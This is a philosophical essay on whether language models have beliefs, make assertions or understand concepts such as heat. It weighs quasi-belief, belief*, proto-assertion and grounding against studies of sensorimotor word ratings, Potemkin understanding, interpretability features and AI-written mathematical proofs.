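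Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's way around this. A system quasi-believes something if it is "behaviorally interpretable" as believing it. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for "quasi-belief". A model that suggests cold water and warns against handing the cup to a toddler therefore quasi-believes that the tea is hot. People can accept this whether they think the model really believes the tea is hot or believes nothing at all.

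Chalmers says that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment quasi-believes that the apartment occupies a certain space, and it can do so without having any mental state.

The prefix "quasi" lets us describe a system without committing ourselves on whether it believes anything, and doesn't imply that it has no beliefs. We can interpret a woman who waits for her tea to cool as believing that it is hot, so she has a quasi-belief as well as a belief. In Bay Area Science's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the abstract for a lecture in May 2026, Chalmers describes models as "at least quasi-agents". The definition doesn't support the further claim that models have *only* quasi-beliefs.

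| | Shallow grasp of heat | Quasi-belief that the tea is hot |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system have a state about heat? | Yes | Left open |
| What does the qualifier limit? | The state's connections, for example to touch and action | Only what the speaker claims |
| Text-only model that gives good advice about the tea | Has it, if any of its states are about heat | Has it |
| Person who waits for the tea to cool | Does not have it, because her grasp is fuller | Has it |

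The relabelling objection doesn't apply to quasi-belief, because Chalmers doesn't present it as a separate state that could replace belief. But quasi-belief doesn't resolve the emptiness objection, since a system can have a quasi-belief without having any state about tea.

Congdon objects that this leaves out the interesting question of whether a model has beliefs or merely quasi-beliefs. We could say that ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about its users, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't seem to him to be one of degree. He thinks we eventually have to answer the question, which is reasonable, though Chalmers never claimed to have answered it.

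Congdon also argues that if someone tells a model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly", and that a state one prompt can reverse is not a psychological state. Chalmers responds to worries about inconsistency by arguing that a consistent core of behaviour is enough for many quasi-beliefs, even if a model has none on topics where it is unstable. He also holds that users talk to a thread, a series of computations linked by the history of one conversation, rather than to the model itself. A villain in one conversation and an assistant in another would then be two quasi-believers who disagree.

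A prompt that arrives halfway through a conversation is harder to explain this way. But the villain may have kept more of its earlier quasi-states than Congdon allows. If it now urges the user to gulp the tea down, its advice makes sense as villainy only if it still takes the tea to be scalding. Its quasi-desires would then have changed without any change in its quasi-belief about the tea.

### Belief with an asterisk

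Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* offers a shallow theory of attitudes, on which only fairly easily observed facts determine what something believes. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous, for example, is to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them and to think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act and react as extraverts do, whatever in the brain causes this.

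Unlike a behaviourist, Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among these surface facts. Someone who believes that the tea is scalding, for example, will tend to feel nervous when a child reaches for it. A system that behaved in all the right ways but had no experiences would be at best an in-between case of belief.

He expects researchers to disagree for a long time about which AI systems are conscious, so he introduces a term that sets consciousness aside. A system has a belief*, with an asterisk, if it has the behavioural dispositions of a believer. By his conditions for language models, a model believes* that a lid keeps tea hot if:

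- it consistently says so when someone asks
- it often says so, or something that fits, when the point is relevant to another answer
- it rarely denies it, denies what plainly follows from it, or claims not to know
- it draws straightforward conclusions from it when they matter to what it is writing
- it keeps to all this unless it receives evidence to the contrary.

Schwitzgebel considers the imprecision of the conditions a strength because human beliefs have fuzzy borders too. In March 2025 he judged that models did not meet the conditions in general, though they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that the element two places to the right of manganese was iron, and a few lines later said that it was cobalt. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results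 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The conditions are still useful for testing newer models. For example, some chatbots readily abandon correct answers when challenged, which violates the last condition.

The asterisk removes any commitment to consciousness and leaves a pattern of behaviour, but it does not distinguish words from other behaviour, as "linguistic" does. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that goes to the drawer where it left a patient's pills, finds that someone has moved them, and says they are supposed to be there. The robot's belief* about the pills is connected to seeing and moving, whereas a text-only model's belief* about lids is connected only to text. Schwitzgebel notes that if belief requires dispositions to act bodily in a shared world, a text-only model could never believe anything.

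One of Schwitzgebel's arguments seems to support the relabelling objection. Suppose that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has all the same dispositions but a very different inner architecture. If we insisted that Jordan merely "schmelieves" it, we would soon want a third word for what the two have in common. That word would be more useful than the other two, and Schwitzgebel thinks its meaning is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe". By the same reasoning, a special word for linguistic belief might be pointless.

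But Trina and Jordan have the same dispositions, unlike a person and a text-only model. If Trina and a model both conclude that a baby's bottle is too hot, Trina will take the bottle away, while the model can only write that somebody should. Anyone deciding who should look after the baby needs to know about that difference. Schwitzgebel holds that our words should track what we care about in other people's beliefs, so by his own standard a separate word can be useful here, though much less so for beliefs about the capital of France.

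### Undemanding beliefs

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street ask which mental states we can reasonably ascribe to models. They first examine two strategies for showing that we should ascribe none.

Critics who use the robustness strategy conclude that a model lacks an ability if it passes a test but fails a slightly altered version. We similarly suspect that a student has memorised the answers if they do well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The paper accepts that such failures can be evidence that an ability is missing, but warns that they may have other causes. For example, models have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, which is more like a problem with eyesight than with counting.

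People fail in systematic ways too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although the ark was Noah's. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash and the boy's surgeon says, "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is his mother, but models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues think the two mistakes may have a similar explanation, since both people and models match a question too quickly to a learned answer.

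This warning also applies to defenders of linguistic understanding, who expect models to do worse on things that people know by touch but rarely write down. One wrong answer about how long someone can hold a hot metal mug would prove little, because the model might have misread the question. Many such errors, alongside good answers about lids and milk, would be much better evidence.

The etiological strategy argues against attributing mental states to a model by appealing to its origins or workings, for example that it only predicts the next token. In one version, the argument is that mental states therefore aren't needed to explain what the model writes. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one without mental states is better, and that neither is obvious. An explanation in terms of neurons doesn't normally compete with one in terms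 of beliefs. "It predicts tokens" would also fit any reply, whereas "it believes that the tea is hot" leads us to expect particular replies. They think the strategy works better against claims that models are conscious, because training on people's descriptions of their experiences plausibly explains how a model can produce such descriptions without having the experiences.

Another version is that models have the wrong sort of history or construction to have mental states at all. Critics who argue this must show what a given state requires, which is usually disputed. Some have argued, for instance, that models cannot represent a reader's state of mind because their training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. But a model might learn to represent people's intentions because doing so helps it predict what they write.

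The paper's own view, modest inflationism, is that we can ascribe knowledge, beliefs and desires to models on undemanding accounts of those states, while being more careful about consciousness, imaginative creativity and moral agency. Its example is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, on which a belief is an inner state that represents something and plays the causal role that beliefs have in everyday psychology. Human belief may also involve self-awareness or emotion. The paper calls a state that meets only Fodor's conditions an "F-belief".

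One objection is that this makes the view trivial. If "belief" just means whatever satisfies Fodor's conditions, a model that satisfies them has beliefs by definition. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the conditions are not arbitrary, because they pick out a real mental kind. This also separates F-beliefs, which have to be inner states with content, from quasi-beliefs, which the vacuum cleaner can have whatever is inside it.

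In the tea example, this requirement means that a model can have an F-belief that the tea is hot only if one of its states represents the tea as hot. According to the emptiness objection, none of them does. Such a state would also be hard to find. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common method, in which researchers list the functions of belief and then check whether some state inside the model performs them. A superficialist could point out that we drew up that list largely by watching how believers behave.

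Modest inflationism also treats people's readiness to ascribe beliefs to models as evidence about what the concept of belief covers. A scientific definition of "plant" can exclude kelp, but it shouldn't exclude most of the things people call plants. Freire and colleagues are more suspicious of these everyday ascriptions. They use "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a human-like mind in patterns of language that are not sufficient evidence of one, much as people see faces in clouds. This definition assumes that the evidence is insufficient, so using the term doesn't show that users are wrong. It does explain why their impressions are of limited help with heat, since a fluent description of a scald would impress a reader whether or not its source had ever encountered anything hot.

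### Partial assertion

Williams and Bayne apply the idea of degrees to assertion by calling chatbots "proto-asserters". They consider four objections to the view that chatbots assert things: that chatbots don't understand their words, lack beliefs and intentions, don't keep track of what their listeners think, and are not subject to the norms of assertion. They argue that many of these objections show only that chatbots have the relevant features in part.

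Understanding is their clearest example. A toddler who says "dino!" at a picture may have only a confused idea of dinosaurs. Concepts such as addition or infinity seem to depend much less on the senses than "red" or "hot" do, so a model may grasp them better.

Williams and Bayne reject two other compromises. According to the first, a chatbot speaks as somebody's proxy, like a child whose father sends her to the shop for flour and remains responsible for what she says there. But when a chatbot suggests adding cold water to tea, usually nobody is in the father's position. The second, from Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), treats conversations with chatbots as make-believe in which the chatbot is a prop. On this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator mainly in being a better prop, but Williams and Bayne think it is also closer than a calculator to really being a speaker.

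They say that proto-assertion stands to assertion "roughly as toddling stands to walking". It has only some of the features of assertion, perhaps in a weak form. They contrast it with Freiman and Miller's "quasi-testimony", which covers even loudspeaker announcements and the dates printed on photographs. Freiman and Miller seem to regard quasi-testimony as a special type of real testimony, so their "quasi" commits them to more than Chalmers's does.

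Calling a mental state "proto" implies that something is missing without specifying what. A toddler who has burned her fingers may be unable to explain what a burn is, whereas a text-only model can explain it but has no sense of touch. Williams and Bayne allow for such differences, and they don't claim that chatbots are closer than toddlers to full assertion. But most of the explanation then comes from a list of each speaker's strengths and weaknesses. To predict how a model will handle questions about hot mugs, we need to know that it lacks touch, and knowing that its understanding is partial doesn't help much.

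### Is the dispute only about words?

With so many senses available, the two sides might agree on all the facts and differ only over what to call them. Leighton comes close to this view in *Do LLMs Speak?* but denies that the debate is merely verbal. Leighton argues that rival theories of meaning share the core idea that language helps people coordinate, draw inferences and correct one another. Suppose a user asks about Paris, the model describes the Louvre, and the user explains that she meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and tells her about the town's replica Eiffel Tower. It has responded to her, repaired a misunderstanding and changed its answer, so Leighton counts it as taking part in a linguistic practice.

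Each theory adds its own requirement, such as intentions, causal links to things or the right kind of function. Whether a model "really" speaks depends on which requirement we adopt. Leighton recommends asking instead in what sense a model takes part in language, and adding a requirement only if it serves the purpose at hand.

Leighton adapts a distinction from the philosopher Huw Price. A thermometer e-represents the temperature because its reading varies with the temperature. A sentence i-represents through its role in reasoning, as "the cat is on the mat" implies that the cat is not in the kitchen. Leighton holds that models' sentences clearly i-represent, while theories differ on whether they also represent the environment. Calling a model's competence "i-representational" therefore credits the model with the inferences but leaves open whether its sentences represent the environment.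 This resembles Sellars's game with only the moves between sentences.

Leighton's minimal account explains how sentences represent the world by what people do with them. If a model warns that a cup of tea is hot and the user touches it and finds it cold, she should reject the warning and the model should withdraw it. Whether the warning is correct then depends on the temperature of the tea. But this dependence comes from the practice that the user and the model share, and it doesn't show that the model has a mental state about tea. Leighton also denies that models take responsibility for what they write. A model told that Australia's capital is Canberra, not Sydney, may apologise and then repeat the mistake in the next conversation. Leighton therefore assigns responsibility to developers, deployers and users.

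One way to check whether a dispute is verbal is to drop the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. Leighton writes that most parties agree that models lack mental states and agency. If they did, the dispute might be about little more than the word "speak". But Cappelen and Dever credit ChatGPT with intentions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have any, so these philosophers would still disagree without that word.

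People who agree that models have no intentions can also disagree about more than which word to use. For example, whether Sita said something false in her remark about the bat is a question about how human speech works. Millière and Buckner likewise trace the disputes over models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

Some of the dispute seems to be verbal. Suppose a critic agrees with Sahlgren and Carlsson about everything a model can and cannot do with the word "hot", and about whether any of its states represent heat, but refuses to call the result "real" understanding. The two sides would then differ only over the word "real". But whether a model that writes well about hot tea will also judge correctly how long someone can hold the cup is a question about what the model can do, which might be settled by testing it but not by choosing a framework.

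## What a model's words are connected to: the evidence of 2025 and 2026

We need a way to measure depth to find out whether a model's grasp of heat is shallow. Shea suggests one in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, replying to Sarah Fisher, who had asked him about language models. On his account, human concepts link general reasoning to special-purpose systems, including those for sensing, moving, finding one's way around and judging what is good or bad. Someone deciding whether to gulp hot tea can use the concept of heat to call on these systems. She imagines the burn, dislikes the prospect and waits. Her grasp of heat is deep by this measure because the concept gives her access to these systems.

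Shea notes that language models seem to have no sensorimotor representations (the kind used in sensing and moving) and no map of space, and that it is unclear whether they represent value. They therefore can't run the simulations that people run. He thinks combining reasoning with simulation helps people cope with the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts matter when something changes. For example, a person carrying a full cup across a room can picture the walk and notice that the dog might get in the way, without listing everything that could happen to the cup.

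Shea doesn't conclude that models have no concepts. He regards "concept" as a theoretical term that people can define in different ways. On a narrow definition, anything that can freely recombine its representations has concepts, including young children, computer programs and perhaps some animals. A demanding definition might add working memory, control of attention and access to the special-purpose systems. He recommends that people say which abilities they mean and what those abilities explain. A defender of linguistic understanding could follow this advice by saying that a model has the concept of heat in the narrow sense, but lacks most of the systems that the concept gives people access to.

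Even counting those systems is difficult. Piantadosi and Hill noted that models trained on text can recover much of how colours are arranged by similarity. Shea asks whether such a model has a special-purpose representation of colour in which it could run simulations. If it does, researchers can't tell how deep its grasp is from a list of its inputs, and have to examine the representations it has formed from them.

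### A shallow system in the human brain

Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* that part of the human brain understands language only shallowly. The core language system, a network of areas on the left side of the brain, responds when people read, speak or listen to speech, but not when they do arithmetic, listen to music or reason. It recognises words, works out how they fit together and builds a rough meaning from how people use those words. This meaning is abstract, in that it stays similar when the same thing is said in other words or another language.

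In brain scans, the brain's language system responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about Sally walking her dog, so its interpretations don't seem to depend on what is possible. Severe damage to it can leave a person's ability to think about the world intact. Casto and colleagues conclude that the system doesn't really understand things and "only knows how people talk about them". They propose that deep understanding requires the brain to export information from the language system to other systems, which model minds, objects and places or handle perception and movement.

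Their best evidence for this exporting comes from how people reason about other minds. A region on the right side of the brain responds when people read a story and work out what a character believes, but not when they make a similar inference about a physical object. It also responds to silent films about what characters think. The evidence for other brain systems is weaker. Some studies have found no exporting at all, and nobody knows whether the areas that recognise faces become active when we read a description of a face.

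If the hypothesis is right, people sometimes understand language only shallowly. Casto and colleagues suggest that shallow understanding may be enough for someone half-listening to a spouse's complaints. But that listener could start paying attention and draw on everything she knows about kitchens and cups, whereas more processing would not give a text-only model a sense of touch.

The brain evidence also gives some support to the emptiness objection. A system that responds equally to sensible and absurd sentences may register what a sentence about tea says without believing it, and nobody thinks the language areas of the brain have beliefs of their own.

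Equating a whole language model with the brain's language system would be a mistake. Casto and colleagues compare that system with early text-only models such as GPT-2, from 2019. They also cite evidence that text-only models can develop separate internal parts for language and for other kinds of thinking without being designed to. Such a model might export information from one part to another, and it would then understand more deeply than the brain's language system does, although its information about the world would still have come from text.

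### Smells, movements and 4,442 words

Casto and colleagues point out that psychologists have no agreed way to measure depth of understanding from behaviour. One substitute is to compare how people and models rate words. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used ratings of about 4,442 words from two surveys of 829 and 3,500 people. Participants rated, for instance, how exciting a flower is, how much they experience it by smelling, and how much by moving the torso. The researchers gave four models the same instructions and ran each model four times.

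People disagree about such things, so the researchers also measured how well individual people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of rating scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Emotion, size, ease of imagining and similar (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Movement (5 scales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
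| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

We would expect the decline from left to right if a model's grasp depends on text. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may be poor because people seldom describe their movements, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body. Either explanation would make a model's grasp of movement shallow, but only the first gives us reason to think that more text would deepen it.

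GPT-4's results don't fit either explanation well. Its ratings for touch agreed with individual people's ratings better than those people agreed with each other, even though it had no experience of touch. Xu and colleagues suspect that pictures helped, because GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had not. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision, and the strength of a scale's relation to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. This evidence is only suggestive, since the models in each pair may also differ in other ways. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) value the study because it helps separate what language and the senses each contribute to concepts.

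The task limits what the results can show about whether a model's grasp is shallow. Someone who rates how much people experience a mug by touch is reporting a fact about people. A model could rate this correctly and still be unable to judge how long anyone can hold a hot mug. It could also do badly because it uses the rating scale oddly.

Later work on training supports this caution. Wu, Conde and colleagues (*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, 2026) trained the small model GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of English words. Agreement between the model and people on how similar other words were to one another rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 means complete agreement. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's score for movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

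The extra training gave the model numbers that people had supplied, but no body. A low score before training therefore doesn't show a fixed limit on what a system without a body can learn about bodies. It is less clear that the model understood touch better afterward. The match between its touch ratings and people's rose from 0.32 to 0.83 after training on English ratings, but only to 0.53 when the researchers presented the sensory information as questions and answers instead. If the model had learned about touch itself, we might expect the format to matter less, though the questions may also have carried less information.

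Both studies rated words in isolation, so "hot" could describe tea or stolen goods. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* provides ratings of ambiguous words in context, which would make a fairer test.

### What comes to mind

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated an experiment in which people had listed whatever came to mind for abstract words, this time with 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For "justice", one person might mention a courtroom and another a feeling of relief. The researchers asked each model for four answers to each of 293 words. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and verbal associations.

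For each category, they checked whether the words that drew many such answers from people also drew many from the models. The best model's correlation with people averaged 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate with each other at an estimated 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and the other two models named above scored 0.26. The models relied too much on verbal associations and mentioned feelings and inner states too rarely. They resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the best model scored 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people.

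The same models did much better when the researchers directly asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. The best model came within about 0.1 of the human level, and larger models did better than smaller ones. In two models from Google's Gemma 3 family, Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features, or patterns of activity, that corresponded to categories of properties, such as social ones. Strengthening a feature made the model list more properties of that kind. The models apparently had the information but, when they answered freely, didn't use it as people do.

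This result supports a distinct shallow state more than any other behavioural result discussed here. A model with an ordinary grasp of justice should link justice to feelings even when nobody asks about the link, as well as when someone does. The gap persists in models from 2026, so it is not just a fault of early systems.

One reason for caution is that a chatbot may list what it takes to be a good answer rather than whatever its internal states most readily produce. In the first experiment, the models also received English translations of the German words that people had responded to. In addition, the human figure compares whole groups, and one person would match a group's average less closely. Chlapanis and colleagues report that changing the instructions or the unit of analysis did not close the gap, which partly answers these concerns.

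The gap between models and people also remained after accounting for whether models handle images. If the gap came from learning only through text, models that also learn from pictures should come noticeably closer to people. This makes "linguistic" a doubtful name for whatever the models have. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that the models' shared pattern may partly reflect similar training data and post-training.

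### Colour without sight

People born blind are a useful comparison because they learn about colour largely from what others say. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study by Judy Kim and colleagues of 20 adults born blind and 19 sighted adults. The researchers concluded that the blind participants had developed a rich understanding of colour through language.

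Blind people had missed some facts about colour but knew why things have the colours they have, which one might not expect of someone who had merely memorised facts. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, report that in earlier work all the sighted participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, but only half the blind participants did. Yet blind and sighted people agreed that two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars.

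To test this further, Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book, which has many colours because they appeal to children, and an instruction manual, which doesn't need them. Both groups gave more colours to the objects that benefit from being colourful, and the size of the difference was statistically the same in each group. A sighted participant explained that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant reasoned that the books were for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

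The researchers gave the same task to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text. (Xu and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained on images too, so one of these descriptions is wrong unless the versions differed.) GPT-4's answers had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of individual blind or sighted people, compared with 0.59 between blind people and the sighted average. On the differences within pairs alone, GPT-4's answers agreed with those of blind people (0.6) but not reliably with those of sighted people (0.23).

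This suggests that a model and a blind person learn some of the same things about colour from language, though they may learn them differently. Hauptman and colleagues think people infer an object's colour from the intentions of whoever made it, whereas GPT-4 might have remembered a great many descriptions. The experiment can't rule out either method for the model. GPT-4's own explanation doesn't help, because its answer about instruction manuals began "Most I've seen", and it hasn't seen any.

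Blind people's knowledge of colour can also have less influence on what they do. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants in one study could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. A person may know that limes are green and still put them with lemons because of the taste. This result looks much like what Chlapanis and colleagues found in models.

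We would not normally say that such a person has a merely linguistic belief that limes are green. She believes it, though she can do less with the belief than a sighted greengrocer can. So the comparison supports the relabelling objection, at least for single properties. It is less helpful for a text-only model, because a blind person still has other connections to a lime, as Helen Keller did.

### Defining without applying

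People can also know a definition and fail to apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that models do this in ways that people don't. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

They argue that exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, regular ways. A student who thinks the three lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch her. If models misunderstand in other ways, passing the same exam is weaker evidence that they understand.

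Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 or 0 to every relevant string of text, for example 1 to every poem that it counts as a haiku. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which the following holds:

If f belongs to F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

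A person who answers every question in the keystone set S correctly must have understood the concept. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers them all correctly but its interpretation of the concept, f, differs from the correct one, f*.

The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40 per cent of the time, whether they had to produce an example or edit one. They also got about 28 per cent of yes-or-no classifications wrong, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that they didn't.

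The researchers tested whether the models' misunderstandings were consistent by having them produce examples and then judge those examples in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. In another test, models wrote their own questions, answered them and graded the answers. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on this test, despite being more consistent about examples.

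A critic may doubt that a correct definition is a keystone even for people, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues respond by also requiring several correct classifications, and find that models that pass this stricter test do only modestly better on further questions. A critic may also object that people would fail these tasks too, since many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy still commit it. The researchers respond with examples of mistakes that no informed person would make, but they don't report people's scores on the same tasks. Those scores matter because the definition of Potemkin understanding depends on which mistakes people make.

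Cappelen and Dever, who pointed out that children also contradict themselves and make things up, would object to inferring from such failures that a model has no mind. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a bad rhyme proves that a model understands nothing, but it doesn't conflict with the narrower claim that a model can define some concepts better than it can apply them.

That claim doesn't fit very well with the view that models have a linguistic understanding, though it may seem to support it. Haikus and descriptions of games are both text, so a system with a good grasp of language should be able to recognise and produce them, even if it has never touched anything. Rhyme is a partial exception, because it depends on sound. The other failures look more like shallow processing or patchy learning than like a grasp that is good with words and weak elsewhere. The seven models also date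 from 2024 and early 2025, so anyone who wants to explain the models of December 2026 would have to repeat the tests on them.

### Looking inside the model

Since both successes and failures can mislead, Millière and Buckner recommend looking beyond behaviour to the mechanisms that produce it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) organises findings about such mechanisms around the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. It distinguishes three kinds of understanding: of concepts, of the state of the world, and of principles.

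A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the different ways one thing can appear. The main example is a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when text in several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, by name or as "the colored bridge in SF", and also in response to pictures of the bridge. Its activity peaked only for that bridge, so it didn't just represent bridges or landmarks in general.

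To test whether the feature affected the model's output or only accompanied mentions of the bridge, the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what physical form it had. The model normally answered that it had none. With the feature fixed, it wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and praised its own orange colour, so the feature evidently affected its output.

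Understanding the state of the world requires links between such features. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of Michael Jordan. A model might write that he is a basketball player just because those words often occur together. Or it might have a feature for Jordan, another for basketball players, and a learned link from the first to the second. That link could then produce the right answer for any description that activates the Jordan feature, including one that never appeared next to the word "basketball". A model at this level should also keep track of changes. In the tea example, it would have to link this particular cup to being hot, and drop the link once the user mentioned that two hours had passed.

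Understanding a principle means replacing many separate facts with a rule that connects them. Beckmann and Queloz point to "grokking", in which a network that has long seemed only to memorise its training examples suddenly becomes good at new ones. When this happens, the network usually becomes simpler inside.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what one small network had learned this way. Its task was addition on a kind of clock with 113 hours, where the count returns to zero after 112. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network had learned to represent each number as an angle, as if it were the position of a clock hand, and to combine angles using rules from trigonometry such as:

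cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Turning a hand by one angle and then by another brings it to the position of the sum, so the same procedure works for every pair of numbers. The network no longer needed to store each answer separately.

Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that models always work like this. They think rules, stored facts and crude shortcuts exist side by side in one model, which would help explain why the same system can produce both good explanations and silly mistakes.

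The findings matter to the emptiness objection because they suggest how a state in a model could be wrong about something. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument that training, like evolution, gives internal states their functions. On that view, the bridge feature would be wrong if it were active when nothing relevant to the bridge was present. In the experiment, however, the researchers activated the feature themselves. A better example would be a mistake the model makes on its own, such as the warning about cold tea, and steering could test whether a feature for hot tea causes it.

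These findings help less in deciding whether a state is merely linguistic. The bridge feature responds to pictures, so it connects words to something besides other words. This is evidence that a model that takes images has a somewhat deeper grasp, but it is not evidence that a text-only model's state is shallow.

### Can interpretability reveal a mental state?

Cappelen and Dever doubt that research of this kind can tell us what a model thinks. They consider a network that identifies animals, one part of which responds most strongly to a certain arrangement of pixels. Researchers see a dog's snout in the arrangement and conclude that the network detects dogs by their snouts. But the label "snout" comes from the researchers. If the network's state is about snouts, something about the network must make it so, and the picture alone doesn't tell us what that is.

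This objection works well against a label based only on what activates a unit most strongly. The evidence for the bridge feature is broader, since the researchers also checked what else activated the feature and what happened when they changed it. A critic can still accept that the feature causes Claude to write about the bridge while denying that the feature itself is about the bridge. Showing that it is requires a theory of content, such as the one based on functions. Cappelen and Dever accept that experimental results, together with further philosophical argument, might support conclusions about what a system represents.

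Cappelen and Dever also argue that a failed search proves little. Suppose a speaker's brain contains a module with all the rules of grammar, but she usually talks using quick shortcuts, which the module occasionally checks and corrects. They say she is still following the rules, even though a scan of her brain in mid-sentence would find only the shortcuts. They add that the corrections could equally come from outside her head, for instance from other speakers.

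If they are right, researchers who find only a tangle of shortcuts behind a model's advice about tea can't conclude that the model has no beliefs about tea. The argument is most persuasive for rules, where a community can plausibly set the standard. It is harder to apply to a particular false belief. Other people can determine what "hot" means, but not whether this model now takes this cup to be hot. A deep theorist holds that this must depend at least partly on something in the model.

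### Mathematics

Mathematical concepts ought to be the easiest case for a system that learns from text, unlike touch and movement, which are the hardest. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reported the proofs that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

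The theorem concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, then:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

A larger grid gives one product for each way of picking a single number from every row and every column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. A ten by ten grid has 3,628,800 products, but shortcuts can compute its determinant in fewer than a thousand steps. The theorem implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

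Nobody can see or touch the permanent of a matrix. Mathematicians learn the concept from a definition and some examples, then use it in calculations and proofs, all of which a system can do in text. A model lacks the feel of a hot cup, which nearly every person has. It is much harder to name anything comparable that a model lacks when it has proved a theorem about permanents that people had failed to prove for decades.

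One candidate is mental imagery, since some mathematicians picture what they are working on. Casto and colleagues report that arithmetic and reasoning don't engage the brain's language system, so a person's grasp of mathematics isn't linguistic in their sense and may well draw on other systems. But a proof that Lean can check doesn't depend on any picture. Imagery may help people find such a proof, and it seems to be one route to understanding rather than part of the concept.

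This doesn't show that making valid inferences is all there is to grasping mathematics. Lean checks every inference in the proof, and few people would say that it understands permanents. It can confirm that a step is correct, but not that it is worth taking. Finding the proof required choosing useful steps from an enormous number of useless ones. A good grasp of permanents also includes explaining the result, recognising permanents in unfamiliar problems and noticing when a question about them is misguided. These abilities go well beyond reciting the definition, but they are all abilities to reason. This won't persuade someone who thinks, like Searle, that no program understands anything. For everyone else, calling a grasp of permanents "linguistic" doesn't seem to imply that anything is missing from it.

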